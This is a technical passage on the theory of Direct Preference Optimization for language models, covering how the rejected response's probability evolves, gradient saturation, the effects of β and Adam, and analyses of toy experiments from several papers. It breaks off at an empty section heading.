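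Every dataset meets the condition on the margins. For example, if the only label favours A over B, lowering both log-probabilities by 1 nat leaves their margin unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues regard this condition as the harder one to meet, and use contradictory labels to meet it: A beats B once, B beats A once, and C never appears. The contradictory labels instead make the optimal margin finite, without which no minimizer would exist.

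In that example, if the reference policy treats A and B equally, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) both minimize the loss. Unanimous labels cause the rejected response to lose probability relative to the chosen one. Probability can also shift to unseen responses because the dataset lacks data about them, and this can happen even when the labels disagree.

### A KL penalty that covers only the dataset

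The usual derivation of DPO begins with a KL penalty over all responses, which would seem to rule out a large shift to unseen ones. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, obtain the same loss from a weaker penalty. Let S be the set of responses to a prompt that appear in the dataset. Their objective is to maximize

E[r(y)] − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs only over the responses in S. At the solution, the difference in reward between two responses in S still equals the difference in their implicit rewards, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss as before. Minimizing that loss therefore gives no assurance that the policy pays any penalty for moving probability outside the dataset.

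The solutions themselves can be very different. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and 1, and C is not in the dataset. The table shows the optimal policies at β = 1.

| Response | Reference | Penalty on all responses | Penalty on A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

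A is e times as likely as B under both optimal policies, so the two policies have the same DPO loss for this pair. With the restricted penalty, however, the chosen response loses more than half its probability.

Asadi and colleagues prove a general form of this. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as every response in S, then each response in S ends with at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. The factor comes from the restricted penalty, where each term π log(π/π_ref) is lowest when π is π_ref/e. Moderately reducing the probability of any response in S therefore lowers the penalty. In a full KL divergence, the terms for other responses would cancel that benefit.

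The derivation does not show that DPO ignores the rest of the distribution in practice. The full penalty leads to the same loss, and which of the resulting policies training reaches depends on the model and the optimizer. In the summarization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, β clearly affected the KL divergence at the end of training.

### Shared parameters and separability

A language model uses the same weights to produce every token, rather than a separate parameter for each response, so an update for one pair also changes the margins of others. Sharing weights can make the optimum finite even when each pair has a single label.

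Suppose a dataset contains 100 prompts, each with a short response and a long one, and raters prefer the short response with probability 0.8. With one label per prompt, about 80 labels favour the short response and 20 the long one. If the policy has a single parameter that controls its preference for short responses on all prompts, fitting these labels is equivalent to fitting 100 labels for one pair, and the best scaled margin is again 1.39. If the policy can treat every prompt differently, it can fit each label exactly, with an infinite margin toward the short response on 80 prompts and toward the long one on 20.

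A standard condition separates these two cases for a log-linear policy, which gives response y a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(y)), where θ is the parameter vector and φ(y) is a feature vector. If d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, the pair's margin is the dot product of d with the change in θ since the start of training.

A dataset is separable if some direction v has a positive dot product with d for every pair. Moving the parameters along v increases every margin in proportion to the distance, so the loss approaches zero and has no minimizer. If some dot products are positive and the rest are zero, only the margins of the pairs with positive products grow, but the loss still has no minimizer. If every direction that increases one margin decreases another, the loss has a finite minimizer. Ford's condition is this rule for a policy with one parameter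 per response.

A model with far more parameters than pairs will usually meet the condition. If the vectors d are linearly independent, some v satisfies v · d = 1 for every pair, whichever responses the labels favour. Independence requires at least as many parameters as pairs, and a model with 8 billion parameters would have about 52,000 for each helpfulness pair in the LLM-jp-4 data. The condition still fails at any parameter count if the same pair has two opposite labels, because these give the vectors d and −d, and no direction has a positive product with both.

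### Policy classes that are too small

Gopalan and colleagues study policies that cannot represent the true rewards. In their loss with expected counts, a pair with n labels and a true preference p contributes n times the KL divergence between p and the policy's predicted preference, plus a constant. If some policy in the class predicts every preference correctly, it minimizes the loss however many labels each pair has. If none does, the DPO solution is a compromise, and the number of labels for each pair determines which errors stay small.

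In one example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. The policy can raise the probability of one of the first two responses only by lowering the probability of the other.

If nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third, the best fit reproduces the first response's true advantage of 1, which requires βθ = 1. At β = 10 the probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The best response is now the least likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97. RLHF with the true rewards and the same policy class would have made θ negative and raised the best response's probability. This failure can occur with no wrong labels and with any number of labels.

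The same policy shows how a small policy class prevents infinite margins. Suppose each pair has one label and all three labels agree with the true rewards. The labels then rank all three responses, so if each response had its own parameter, the probabilities of the two worse responses would go to zero. With the single parameter θ, however, fitting the label that favours the first response over the third requires a positive θ, while fitting the other two requires a negative one. The loss is therefore lowest at a finite value, βθ = −0.76.

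Here a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, as intended. The odds of the first response against the best one are e^(−1.51/β) times their reference value, a factor of 0.22 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 10. But the policy cannot reproduce the full ranking at any β, because it puts the first and third responses in the wrong order.

### How far this applies to language models

A language model is not log-linear, so separability does not apply to it directly. Gopalan and colleagues use a linear approximation around the reference policy. The approximation becomes accurate for large β, because the policy then stays close to the reference. An infinite margin would put the policy as far from the reference as possible, so the approximation cannot show whether such a margin exists.

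A different argument covers the case where all the responses share the same weights. Suppose that each prompt occurs with only one chosen response, and that some setting of the weights makes the model memorize it, so that at every position the next token of the chosen response has a higher score than any other token. Multiplying the output layer's weights by a factor multiplies all these scores by the same factor. As the factor grows, the probability of each chosen response goes to 1. Each rejected response differs from the chosen one at some token, and the probability of the rejected response's first differing token goes to 0. Every margin in the dataset therefore goes to infinity.

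The zero-probability result therefore doesn't require one parameter per response. Enough capacity to memorize one response per prompt is enough. The argument shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may end long before a model with that capacity has memorized its labels. The argument also fails if the dataset contains the same prompt and pair with opposite labels.

When the chosen and rejected responses share tokens, training can affect the chosen response differently. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words policy, which draws every token of a response independently from one distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has four words (the, cat, dog, sat) with equal reference probabilities, and a single label favours "the cat sat" over "the dog sat". The responses differ in only one word, so gradient descent raises the parameter for "cat", lowers the one for "dog" by the same amount,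 and leaves the other two unchanged.

The probability of the chosen response first rises from 0.016 to a peak of 0.022 at a margin of 1.39 nats. After that it falls, because the growing probability of "cat" reduces the probabilities of "the" and "sat", which are also in the chosen response. At a margin of 10 nats, the chosen response has a probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, the rejected one has 2 × 10⁻⁹, and "cat cat cat" has 0.96.

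Fisch and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that training never raises a certain upper bound on the chosen response's probability. The probability itself can rise for a while below that bound, as the example shows. In the limit, the probabilities of both responses go to zero, but the rejected response's probability falls faster, so the margin still goes to infinity.

The bag-of-words policy also cannot separate two responses that contain the same words in a different order. Their word counts are identical, so the margin stays at zero however long training runs. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can separate them because it can take word order into account. It can also raise the probability of "cat" only after "the", which the bag-of-words policy cannot do. A transformer can therefore have weights that send the chosen response's probability toward 1, as well as weights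 that send both responses' probabilities toward zero.

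## Theory of gradient descent: how fast the rejected probability falls and when it stalls

A language model with enough capacity can give every rejected response in the dataset almost no probability. How close training gets to this depends on the gradient, which sets the size of each update under plain gradient descent.

### The gradient and its saturation

For one pair, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), and its derivative with respect to the margin is

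∂L/∂Δ = −β σ(−βΔ) = −β / (1 + e^u).

The derivative is negative at every margin, so gradient descent on a single pair always increases the margin. Its size is β times σ(−u), the probability of the opposite label under the implicit rewards. σ(−u) is 0.5 at the start of training and close to e^(−u) once u is large, so the gradient shrinks toward zero as u grows, an effect called gradient saturation.

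Saturation depends only on u, but the odds of the rejected response against the chosen one depend on Δ = u/β. The table compares the two, and its last three columns give the factor e^(−u/β) by which the reference odds are multiplied.

| Scaled margin u | σ(−u) | Odds factor at β = 0.1 | At β = 1 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.050 | 0.74 |
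| 5 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.0067 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 |

At u = 5, σ(−u) is 0.7%. The odds have then fallen by a factor of e^50 if β = 0.1, but are still at 61% of their reference value if β = 10. A small gradient therefore means that the loss is small, but it doesn't indicate the rejected response's probability unless β is also known.

### An exact solution for one pair

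The simplest policy has free logits: each response has one adjustable number, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The log-ratio of two responses is the difference between their logits. Gradient descent on one pair therefore raises the chosen response's logit and lowers the rejected one's at the same rate, βσ(−u), and leaves all other logits unchanged. The margin grows at twice that rate:

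dΔ/dt = 2β σ(−βΔ).

Here t is training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The equation describes gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Multiplying both sides by β and separating the variables gives (1 + e^u) du = 2β² dt. Since u is zero at the start, the solution is

u + e^u − 1 = 2β²t.

Kruzhilov derives the same equation for a general model, with J² in place of the 2. J is the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to the model's parameters, so it measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects the margin. The derivation assumes that J stays constant during training.

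While u is small, the margin grows in proportion to time, Δ ≈ βt. Once e^u is much larger than the other terms, u is approximately log(2β²t), and the odds of the rejected response are approximately

(2β²t)^(−1/β)

times their reference value. At this stage, doubling the training time always adds about 0.69 to u. At β = 0.1, that divides the odds by about 1,000. At β = 1 it halves them, and at β = 10 it reduces them by only 7%.

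The rejected probability can approach zero even though the gradient fades. Gradient flow on one pair can settle at a finite margin only if the derivative is exactly zero there. The DPO derivative is never zero at a finite margin, so saturation slows the margin's growth from linear to logarithmic without stopping it.

In this simple model, the rise in the chosen logit and the fall in the rejected logit each contribute half the margin. If both responses have tiny reference probabilities, as full-length responses do, a margin of 29 nats multiplies the chosen probability by about 2 million and divides the rejected probability by the same number. Language models may split the change differently because they share weights between responses.

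### How β affects a run of fixed length

The next table gives the margin Δ in nats at four training times. The values come from solving the equation above numerically, not from training runs.

| Training time t | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 29 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 53 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 99 | 14.5 |

At t = 1,000, the middle value of β gives the largest margin. With β = 0.01, the gradient has barely saturated (u = 0.1), but it has been small from the start because of the factor β. With β = 1, the gradient started 100 times larger but has since saturated (u = 7.6). By t = 1,000,000, the margins are in the order that the usual reading of β predicts, with the smallest β furthest from the reference policy.

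For any fixed t, the margin is largest when u is exactly 2 at the end of the run. This happens at β = 2.05/√t, which gives a margin of 0.98√t. For t = 1,000, the best β is 0.065 and the margin is 31 nats.

The one-pair solution bears out the remark by Fisch and colleagues that β affects only the speed of this growth, and adds two details. First, a larger β does not always slow the margin down. A margin of 10 nats takes a training time of about 1,030 at β = 0.01 but only 136 at β = 0.1. Second, the slowdown at large β is exponential, because the time to reach a margin of Δ is

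t = (βΔ + e^(βΔ) − 1) / (2β²).

The same 10-nat drop in log-odds takes about 11,000 at β = 1 and about 10⁴¹ at β = 10. With β = 10, the rejected response's probability still goes to zero in the limit, but no actual run could reduce its odds by even a factor of 20,000 on this pair. At β = 0.1, which many DPO runs use, that reduction happens early.

### A stopping tolerance

Real training has noise and a finite length, and Kruzhilov represents both with a single number, the stopping tolerance s. In this model, a pair stops moving when the size of its derivative, βσ(−βΔ), falls to s. Solving for the margin gives

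Δ* = (1/β) log(β/s − 1), for β > 2s.

The derivative starts at β/2. If β is at most 2s, the derivative is already no greater than the tolerance s, so the policy does not move. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone. Above 2s, the stopping margin rises quickly to a peak of about 0.28/s at β ≈ 4.6s, then falls roughly as log(β/s)/β.

The table gives the results for s = 0.001. The last column is the time a pair with free logits would need to reach Δ*, calculated from the one-pair equation.

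| β | Scaled margin u | Stopping margin Δ* (nats) | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.69 | 231 | 94,000 |
| 0.0046 | 1.28 | 278 | 92,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.20 | 220 | 51,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.60 | 46 | 5,100 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 6.9 | 500 |

For most of these values of β, the rejected response has lost almost all its odds by the time training stalls at this tolerance. At β = 0.1, its odds are multiplied by e^(−46), or about 10⁻²⁰. In the dead zone, the rejected response keeps its probability only because the model has learned nothing.

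The tolerance model and a fixed training time both predict a peak at an intermediate β, but for different reasons. In a run of length 1,000, the pair would reach its stopping margin at β = 1, but only 29 of the required 46 nats at β = 0.1. The predictions also differ away from the peak. At very small β, a fixed training time gives a small positive margin of about βt, while the tolerance model gives exactly zero. At large β, raising β tenfold adds about 4.6 to the final u for a fixed training time, but only 2.3 for a fixed tolerance. Kruzhilov notes that the tolerance model applies only if training saturates before the run ends.

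The tolerance s also depends on the learning rate η, so the loss alone does not determine it. If the margin stalls when its average increase per update falls below the size of its random fluctuations, then s equals that size divided by ηJ². Doubling η halves s if the fluctuations stay the same, which raises the final u by about 0.69.

The formula also treats J as constant. For a language model with 4 billion parameters, Kruzhilov estimates J at about 250 at the start of training and about 360 to 370 by the end of the first epoch, which roughly doubles J². These estimates come from the average gradient of a batch, where the gradients of different pairs partly cancel, so they do not describe a typical pair.

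For these reasons, Δ* is a ceiling for one idealized pair, not a forecast of the average margin. In Kruzhilov's runs at β = 0.0025, the ceiling was 429 nats, and the measured margin on held-out pairs averaged 152 nats.

The peak and the dead zone both come from the factor β in front of the sigmoid. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β, which leaves its infimum at an infinite margin but changes the derivative to −σ(−βΔ). The stopping margin becomes (1/β) log((1 − s)/s), which always falls as β rises. The margin after a fixed training time also falls as β rises. At t = 1,000, the one-pair margins are 290, 53 and 7.6 nats for β = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Dividing by β therefore makes β behave as the KL interpretation suggests, but at small β it also pushes the rejected response's probability much further toward zero.

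### Adam partly cancels the saturation

Language-model developers usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square. The update is the first average divided by the square root of the second plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. Multiplying all the gradients by the same number therefore hardly changes the updates.

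Kruzhilov writes the DPO gradient for a parameter as βh, where h contains σ(−u) and the parameter's effect on the margin. The size of the update is then

η × mean(h) / (rms(h) + ε/β),

where mean and rms (root mean square) stand for Adam's running averages. β remains only in the last term, so it matters only if it is as small as ε/rms(h) or smaller. Kruzhilov estimates this threshold at 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ at the start of one run and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ at the start of another, far below the usual values of β. Both thresholds fell during training as the gradients grew. Under AdamW, the dead zone therefore appears only at extremely small β.

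Kruzhilov's derivation is about the constant factor β, but h also contains σ(−u), so the same division cancels much of the saturation too. For one pair with free logits and no gradient noise, the gradient's average and root mean square stay nearly equal as long as the gradient shrinks slowly. Each logit then moves by about η per update, so the margin grows by about 2η, however small σ(−u) has become.

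This speed has a limit. With the usual settings, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 updates. If u increases by more than about 0.0005 per update, the gradient falls faster than this average can follow, and the updates shrink until u grows at a steady rate just under 0.0005 per update. Both below this limit and at it, u grows linearly with the number of updates instead of logarithmically. Reaching u = 10 takes 145 times as long as reaching u = 5 under plain gradient descent, but only about twice as many updates under Adam.

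The linear growth ends when the gradients become comparable to ε. At β = 0.1, this happens when u is about 12.6, a margin of 126 nats. This estimate starts from the threshold of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ and assumes that only σ(−u) changes.

In real training, Adam cancels saturation only when it affects most of the dataset and the remaining gradients point in a consistent direction. Adam rescales the update to each parameter, not the contribution of each pair. If a batch mixes saturated and unsaturated pairs, the unsaturated ones dominate Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square, and the saturated ones get no extra weight. If gradients change sign from batch to batch, their mean is near zero but their root mean square is large, so the updates stay small.

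### When many pairs share the same weights

In a run with two passes over the data, such as LLM-jp-4's, almost all updates come from batches that do not contain a given pair. These updates can still change the pair's margin, because every pair's margin depends on the same model weights.

For a batch of B pairs, Kruzhilov gives the change in the margin of pair k after one small update as

(ηβ/B) Σ σ(−uᵢ) Kₖᵢ,

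where the sum runs over the pairs i in the batch. Kₖᵢ is the dot product of the gradients of Δₖ and Δᵢ. It is positive if raising one margin also raises the other, and negative if it lowers it.

Im and Li (2024) derive these terms in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* for single-token responses when only the model's output layer changes. Kₖᵢ is then the dot product of the model's internal representations of the two prompts, multiplied by a number that depends on the response tokens. This number is 2 if both pairs have the same chosen token and the same rejected token, −2 if the tokens have swapped roles, and 0 if the pairs share no tokens. For a single pair whose prompt representation has length 1, the equation reduces to the free-logit equation above.

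One example is a dataset of statements that a person with a given trait would or would not make. Each prompt contains a statement and a question about whether the model would say it, and the preferred answer is either "Yes" or "No". When two statements have opposite labels, the preferred token for one is the rejected token for the other, so if the model represents the statements similarly, training on one reduces the margin of the other.

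Because of these interactions, a pair's margin can keep changing after its own gradient has almost vanished. Suppose pair 1 has reached u = 10 and pair 2 is still at u = 0. Let K be 2 for each pair with itself and 0.2 between them. Pair 2 then raises pair 1's margin about 1,100 times as fast as pair 1 does itself. If K between them is −0.2, pair 1 loses margin instead. Its own gradient grows as u falls, and if pair 2 stayed at u = 0, the two effects would balance when pair 1 reached u = 2.9. A rejected response can therefore keep losing probability after its own pair saturates if other pairs also push it down, and conflicting pairs can keep a margin small.

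### Maximum-margin classification

If the dataset is separable, some change in the weights increases every margin at once. Logistic regression has the same loss, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that on separable data its weight vector grows without bound, at a logarithmic rate, while its direction converges. The limiting direction has the largest margin, which means it maximizes the smallest score among the training examples for a weight vector of fixed length.

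Suppose the weights have moved a distance R in a direction that raises every scaled margin by at least γ per unit of distance. The smallest scaled margin is then γR, and the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−γR). Because R grows at this rate, it increases logarithmically, like (log t)/γ, as the margin of a single pair does.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the theorem to DPO. They use a tangent-kernel approximation, which replaces each scaled margin with a linear function of the change in the weights:

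uᵢ ≈ Φᵢ · w.

Here w is the change in the weights since the start of training, and Φᵢ is the gradient of uᵢ at the start. DPO then becomes logistic regression on the vectors Φᵢ, so w converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution under gradient flow.

The solution depends only on some of the pairs, the support pairs, whose scaled margins grow most slowly. The reason is visible in the formula for the weights at time T,

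w(T) = Σ Aᵢ(T) Φᵢ,

where Aᵢ(T) is the total of σ(−uᵢ) over the training time so far. Once a pair is easy, its σ(−uᵢ) is close to zero and its total stops growing. Hard pairs continue to add to theirs. Since the limiting direction raises all the margins, the easy pairs also go to infinity, and faster than the support pairs. In this approximation every rejected response in a separable dataset ends at zero relative to its chosen response, including those whose own gradients vanished early.

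Sasaki and Sato tracked the totals Aᵢ during training on 1,000 pairs. If all pairs contributed equally, the top tenth of pairs would account for 10% of the total. In GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), their share rose from 11% after one epoch to 44% after 1,000 epochs. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose from 12% to 52% within three epochs. The uneven saturation that the theory predicts also appears in short runs, although we cannot conclude from them that the weights have reached the limiting direction.

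In a separate run of GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs, they recorded the log-probabilities of whole responses, averaged over the pairs.

| Epoch | Chosen (nats) | Rejected (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The difference grew by 0.43 nats per epoch between epochs 1 and 100 and by 0.08 between epochs 100 and 1,000, so growth slowed by a factor of about five but did not stop. The log-probability of the chosen response also fell by 61 nats over the whole period, whereas in the free-logit model it would have risen.

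This approximation, like the linear one that Gopalan and colleagues use, is unreliable at an infinite margin, and Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that it may not hold throughout a large model's training. It is more useful for showing which pairs dominate the updates than for proving that a particular language model's rejected probability reaches zero.

### What keeps the margin finite in practice

Kruzhilov points out that under DPO the margin rises on average and has no finite equilibrium. When a margin appears to level off, the cause is some combination of saturation, random fluctuations, a falling learning rate and the end of the run.

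If the learning rate changes during training, t in the one-pair solution is the sum of the learning rates of all the updates. A cosine schedule that rises from zero and returns to zero has about half the sum of a constant schedule with the same peak. At β = 0.1, this reduces t from 1,000 to 500 and the margin from 29 to 22 nats. A faster decay reduces t much more. If the learning rate at update n is 1/n, t is only 14.4 after a million updates, and at β = 1 the margin is 3.3 nats, compared with 14.5 for a constant learning rate of 1. If the learning rates have a finite sum, the one-pair margin stays finite even with infinitely many updates.

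A developer can also keep the weights within a distance R of their starting point by moving them back to the nearest allowed point whenever they go beyond it. For a log-linear policy and a pair whose feature vectors differ by d, the margin then cannot exceed R times the length of d. Training on that pair alone ends at this maximum for every positive β. The rejected response keeps some probability. R determines how much, and β affects only how long training takes to reach the maximum margin.

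Early stopping requires no change to the loss or the weights, but its effect depends on β and on when the developer stops. For a single pair, the loss falls to half its initial value at u = 0.88. At β = 0.1, this takes a training time of 115, and the odds of the rejected response fall to 0.00015 of their reference value. At β = 0.5, the odds at the same loss are 0.17 of their reference value.

Im and Li analyse DPO early in training, after a finite number of gradient steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. They give conditions under which every training pair has a positive margin with high probability, then bound the error on new pairs, counting a pair as correct if its margin is positive. The conditions depend on how many distinct preferences the dataset covers and how similar the responses are in structure. More examples of each preference reduce the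 training time needed. Because these results don't require a large margin, DPO can learn to order the pairs correctly long before it approaches its optimum.

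## Experiments on small artificial problems

When a policy chooses among only a few responses, a researcher can inspect the probability of every response, including those that never appear in the data. Azar and colleagues used such problems to test the zero-probability result. Two later papers used somewhat larger ones to study how DPO moves probability during training.

### Three responses in a total order

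Azar and colleagues' first experiment has three responses (a, b and c) and no prompt. The policy is a softmax over three free logits. They trained it with Adam for 18,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing nine pairs with replacement from the dataset for each mini-batch. They repeated each run with ten random seeds and reported the mean with a 95% confidence interval, which was very narrow.

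The dataset labels each pair of responses once. Of the eight possible sets of labels, two form a cycle and six put the responses in a total order. The experiment uses a total order, called D1:

D1 = {(a, b), (b, c), (a, c)},

where (a, b) means that a is the chosen response and b the rejected one.

DPO converged to the deterministic policy that puts all its probability on a, at every β tested. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. Both results agree with the exact optima. For DPO, the probabilities of b and c go to zero, as they do for every response below the top one in any total order. For IPO, the three target margins of 1/(2β) cannot all be met, since the margin of a over c is the sum of the other two. The loss is smallest when the margin between neighbours is 1/(3β). With a uniform reference policy, this gives the following probabilities.

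| β | IPO: a | IPO: b | IPO: c | DPO limit: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1, 0, 0 |

The two methods are hard to tell apart on this dataset at β = 0.1, a common setting for language models. The difference is clear only at larger β.

### How much the training length matters

Adam moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per update, so 18,000 updates at 0.01 can move a logit by about 180. Two logits moving in opposite directions could produce a margin of 360 nats. Each pair in D1 also appears about 54,000 times during training, compared with twice in the LLM-jp-4 run.

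The choice of optimizer also matters, because Adam cancels much of the gradient saturation. The next table gives approximate margins for a single pair with free logits after 18,000 updates at this learning rate. They were calculated assuming no gradient noise and the usual Adam settings, and are not results from the paper.

| β | Plain gradient descent (nats) | Adam (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 310 |
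| 0.1 | 12 | 110 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With Adam, the rejected response has almost no probability left at β = 1 and below. At β = 10, it still has about a sixth of its reference odds, even after this long a run. Azar and colleagues conclude that DPO ignores the reference policy no matter how strong the regularization is. That is true in the limit, but a run of this length could not show it at a very large β. They give the values of β only in their figures.

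Other experiments of this type use much less training. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a softmax policy over ten responses offline with 1,000 AdamW updates at the same learning rate. These updates can move a logit by about 10.

### The dataset D3

A second experiment by Azar and colleagues includes a response that never wins a comparison. They report that DPO sets the probability of this response to zero at any β, while under IPO the probability changes gradually with β. They consider this case much more common in real data than the first, but less disruptive because it distorts only one probability. When there are many possible responses and few labels, most responses appear rarely and may never win.

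The dataset printed for this experiment is

D3 = {(a, b), (b, a)}.

The dataset does not contain c, so the described result cannot follow from it. The DPO loss for these two labels is −log σ(u) − log σ(−u), where u is β times the margin of a over b. This margin depends only on the logits of a and b, so the gradient for c's logit is exactly zero and Adam never changes it. The loss is lowest at u = 0, where the policy starts. The IPO loss also depends only on this margin, so its gradient for c's logit is also zero. This is also why the IPO loss had many minimizers in Azar and colleagues' example with an unseen third response.

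Random mini-batches change this result very little. A batch of nine can't contain equal numbers of the two labels, so each update moves the logits of a and b by equal amounts in opposite directions, either slightly apart or slightly together. On average these movements cancel. At β = 0.1 they lower c's probability by less than 1% of its value.

Adding one comparison that c loses would produce the behaviour that Azar and colleagues describe. With (a, b), (b, a) and (b, c), for example, DPO keeps the odds between a and b at their reference value and sends the probability of c to zero. If the reference policy is uniform, IPO gives c a probability of 0.003 at β = 0.1, 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.32 at β = 10. But this dataset has three labels, while D3 has two according to the text.

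The preprint, which Azar and colleagues last revised in November 2023, and the 2024 conference version print the same D3 and description. The figure's caption refers to D3 without listing its pairs, and the conference checklist states that the authors did not provide source code. One can therefore establish only that the printed dataset and the reported result do not match.

The theoretical claim still holds for a response that appears in the data and loses every comparison, but not for one that never appears. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the related point that DPO gives the policy no signal to move toward a high-reward response outside the distribution that produced the data.

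### Four responses with intransitive preferences

The conference version adds an experiment with four responses, where the preferences between them are not all consistent with a ranking. Each entry in the table is the probability that the row's response beats the column's. The last column gives each row's average.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
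| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The first three responses form a cycle in which y₁ usually beats y₂, y₂ usually beats y₃, and y₃ usually beats y₁. The fourth, y₄, beats each of them with probability 0.75. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO picks y₄, whereas DPO picks y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 probability that y₁ beats y₂. They also report that IPO moves toward the uniform reference policy as β grows, but DPO does not.

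The fitted DPO model reproduces each response's average win rate against μ, so DPO ranks the responses by this average, which is also IPO's score. If both methods use the same μ and a uniform reference policy, their exact optima must have the same top response at every β, so the optima do not explain the different choices.

With equal sampling, that response is y₄. Its implicit reward under DPO is about 0.85 higher than that of y₁, so at β = 0.1 the policy gives y₄ almost all the probability. Even the average log-odds, the score in the ΨPO objective related to DPO, is higher for y₄ (0.82) than for y₁ (0.60).

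The exact DPO optimum also approaches the uniform policy as β grows, because every preference in the table lies strictly between 0 and 1. At β = 10, y₄ would have a probability of 0.27. A small sample of labels could change both results, since a preference of 0.99 will usually look unanimous and some pairs may be compared more often than others. The paper does not give the number of labels or the number of comparisons per pair, so the cause of the reported difference remains unclear.

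### A small network with four prompts

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) replaced the free logits with a three-layer neural network that takes a prompt as input and outputs a probability for each response. Their toy model has four prompts and ten responses. Responses 1 to 4 are chosen, 5 to 8 are rejected, and 9 and 10 never appear in the preference data. Each prompt has one best response, which always wins, so the preferences are deterministic.

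Before DPO, the network was trained to give each chosen and each rejected response a probability of 0.12, which left 0.02 for each of the two unseen responses. DPO then ran for 500 epochs.

Early in training, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The probability of the rejected responses fell so sharply that the paper also plots it on a logarithmic scale, although the text gives no final value. Later, the chosen responses also began to lose probability, while the unseen responses gained it. The best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6.

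If the logits were free, the chosen probability could only rise, so this later decline must come from the weights that the prompts and responses share. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also points out that the loss does little to prevent the decline.

Yan and colleagues also varied the starting probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Each could start at 0.12, representing a response sampled from the policy itself, or 0.02, representing one from another source, which gives four combinations. The unseen responses gained little when the chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12. They argue that a rejected response with a higher starting probability takes longer to become negligible. With free logits, however, the starting value would not affect the factor by which the odds fall, because the DPO gradient depends only on the change from the reference. Any difference in that factor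 would again have to come from the shared weights.

### Does the rejected response's gradient vanish or explode?

Yan and colleagues explain the sharp fall with a gradient that grows without bound, which seems to contradict gradient saturation. For β below 1, they show that the derivative of the loss with respect to π(y_l) goes to infinity as π(y_l) approaches zero, while the derivative with respect to π(y_w) goes to zero. The ratio of the first derivative to the second is

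−π(y_w) / π(y_l).

These are derivatives with respect to probabilities. Training changes logits, and a small change in a logit changes a small probability only slightly. Multiplying each derivative by its probability gives the derivative with respect to the log-probability, and these have the same size for both responses:

β σ(−u).

Suppose that both responses had a reference probability of 0.12, that the chosen one is now at 0.6 and the rejected one at 10⁻⁶, and that β = 0.1. The derivative of the DPO loss is about 21,000 with respect to the rejected probability and about −0.035 with respect to the chosen probability. The derivatives with respect to log-probabilities drive training, and both have a magnitude of 0.021, less than half their initial value of 0.05. Yan and colleagues find, in an appendix, that the token-level gradients for the two responses are of similar size.

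In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) rely on the same ratio to argue that DPO puts too much weight on rejected responses. Yet their formula for one update at β = 1 changes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, assuming the logits' gradients are similar in length and barely overlap. The unequal derivatives therefore do not show that DPO lowers the rejected log-probability faster than it raises the chosen one. In the toy model, that difference must come from how the network's weights affect the two responses.

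### Twenty prompts and graded preferences

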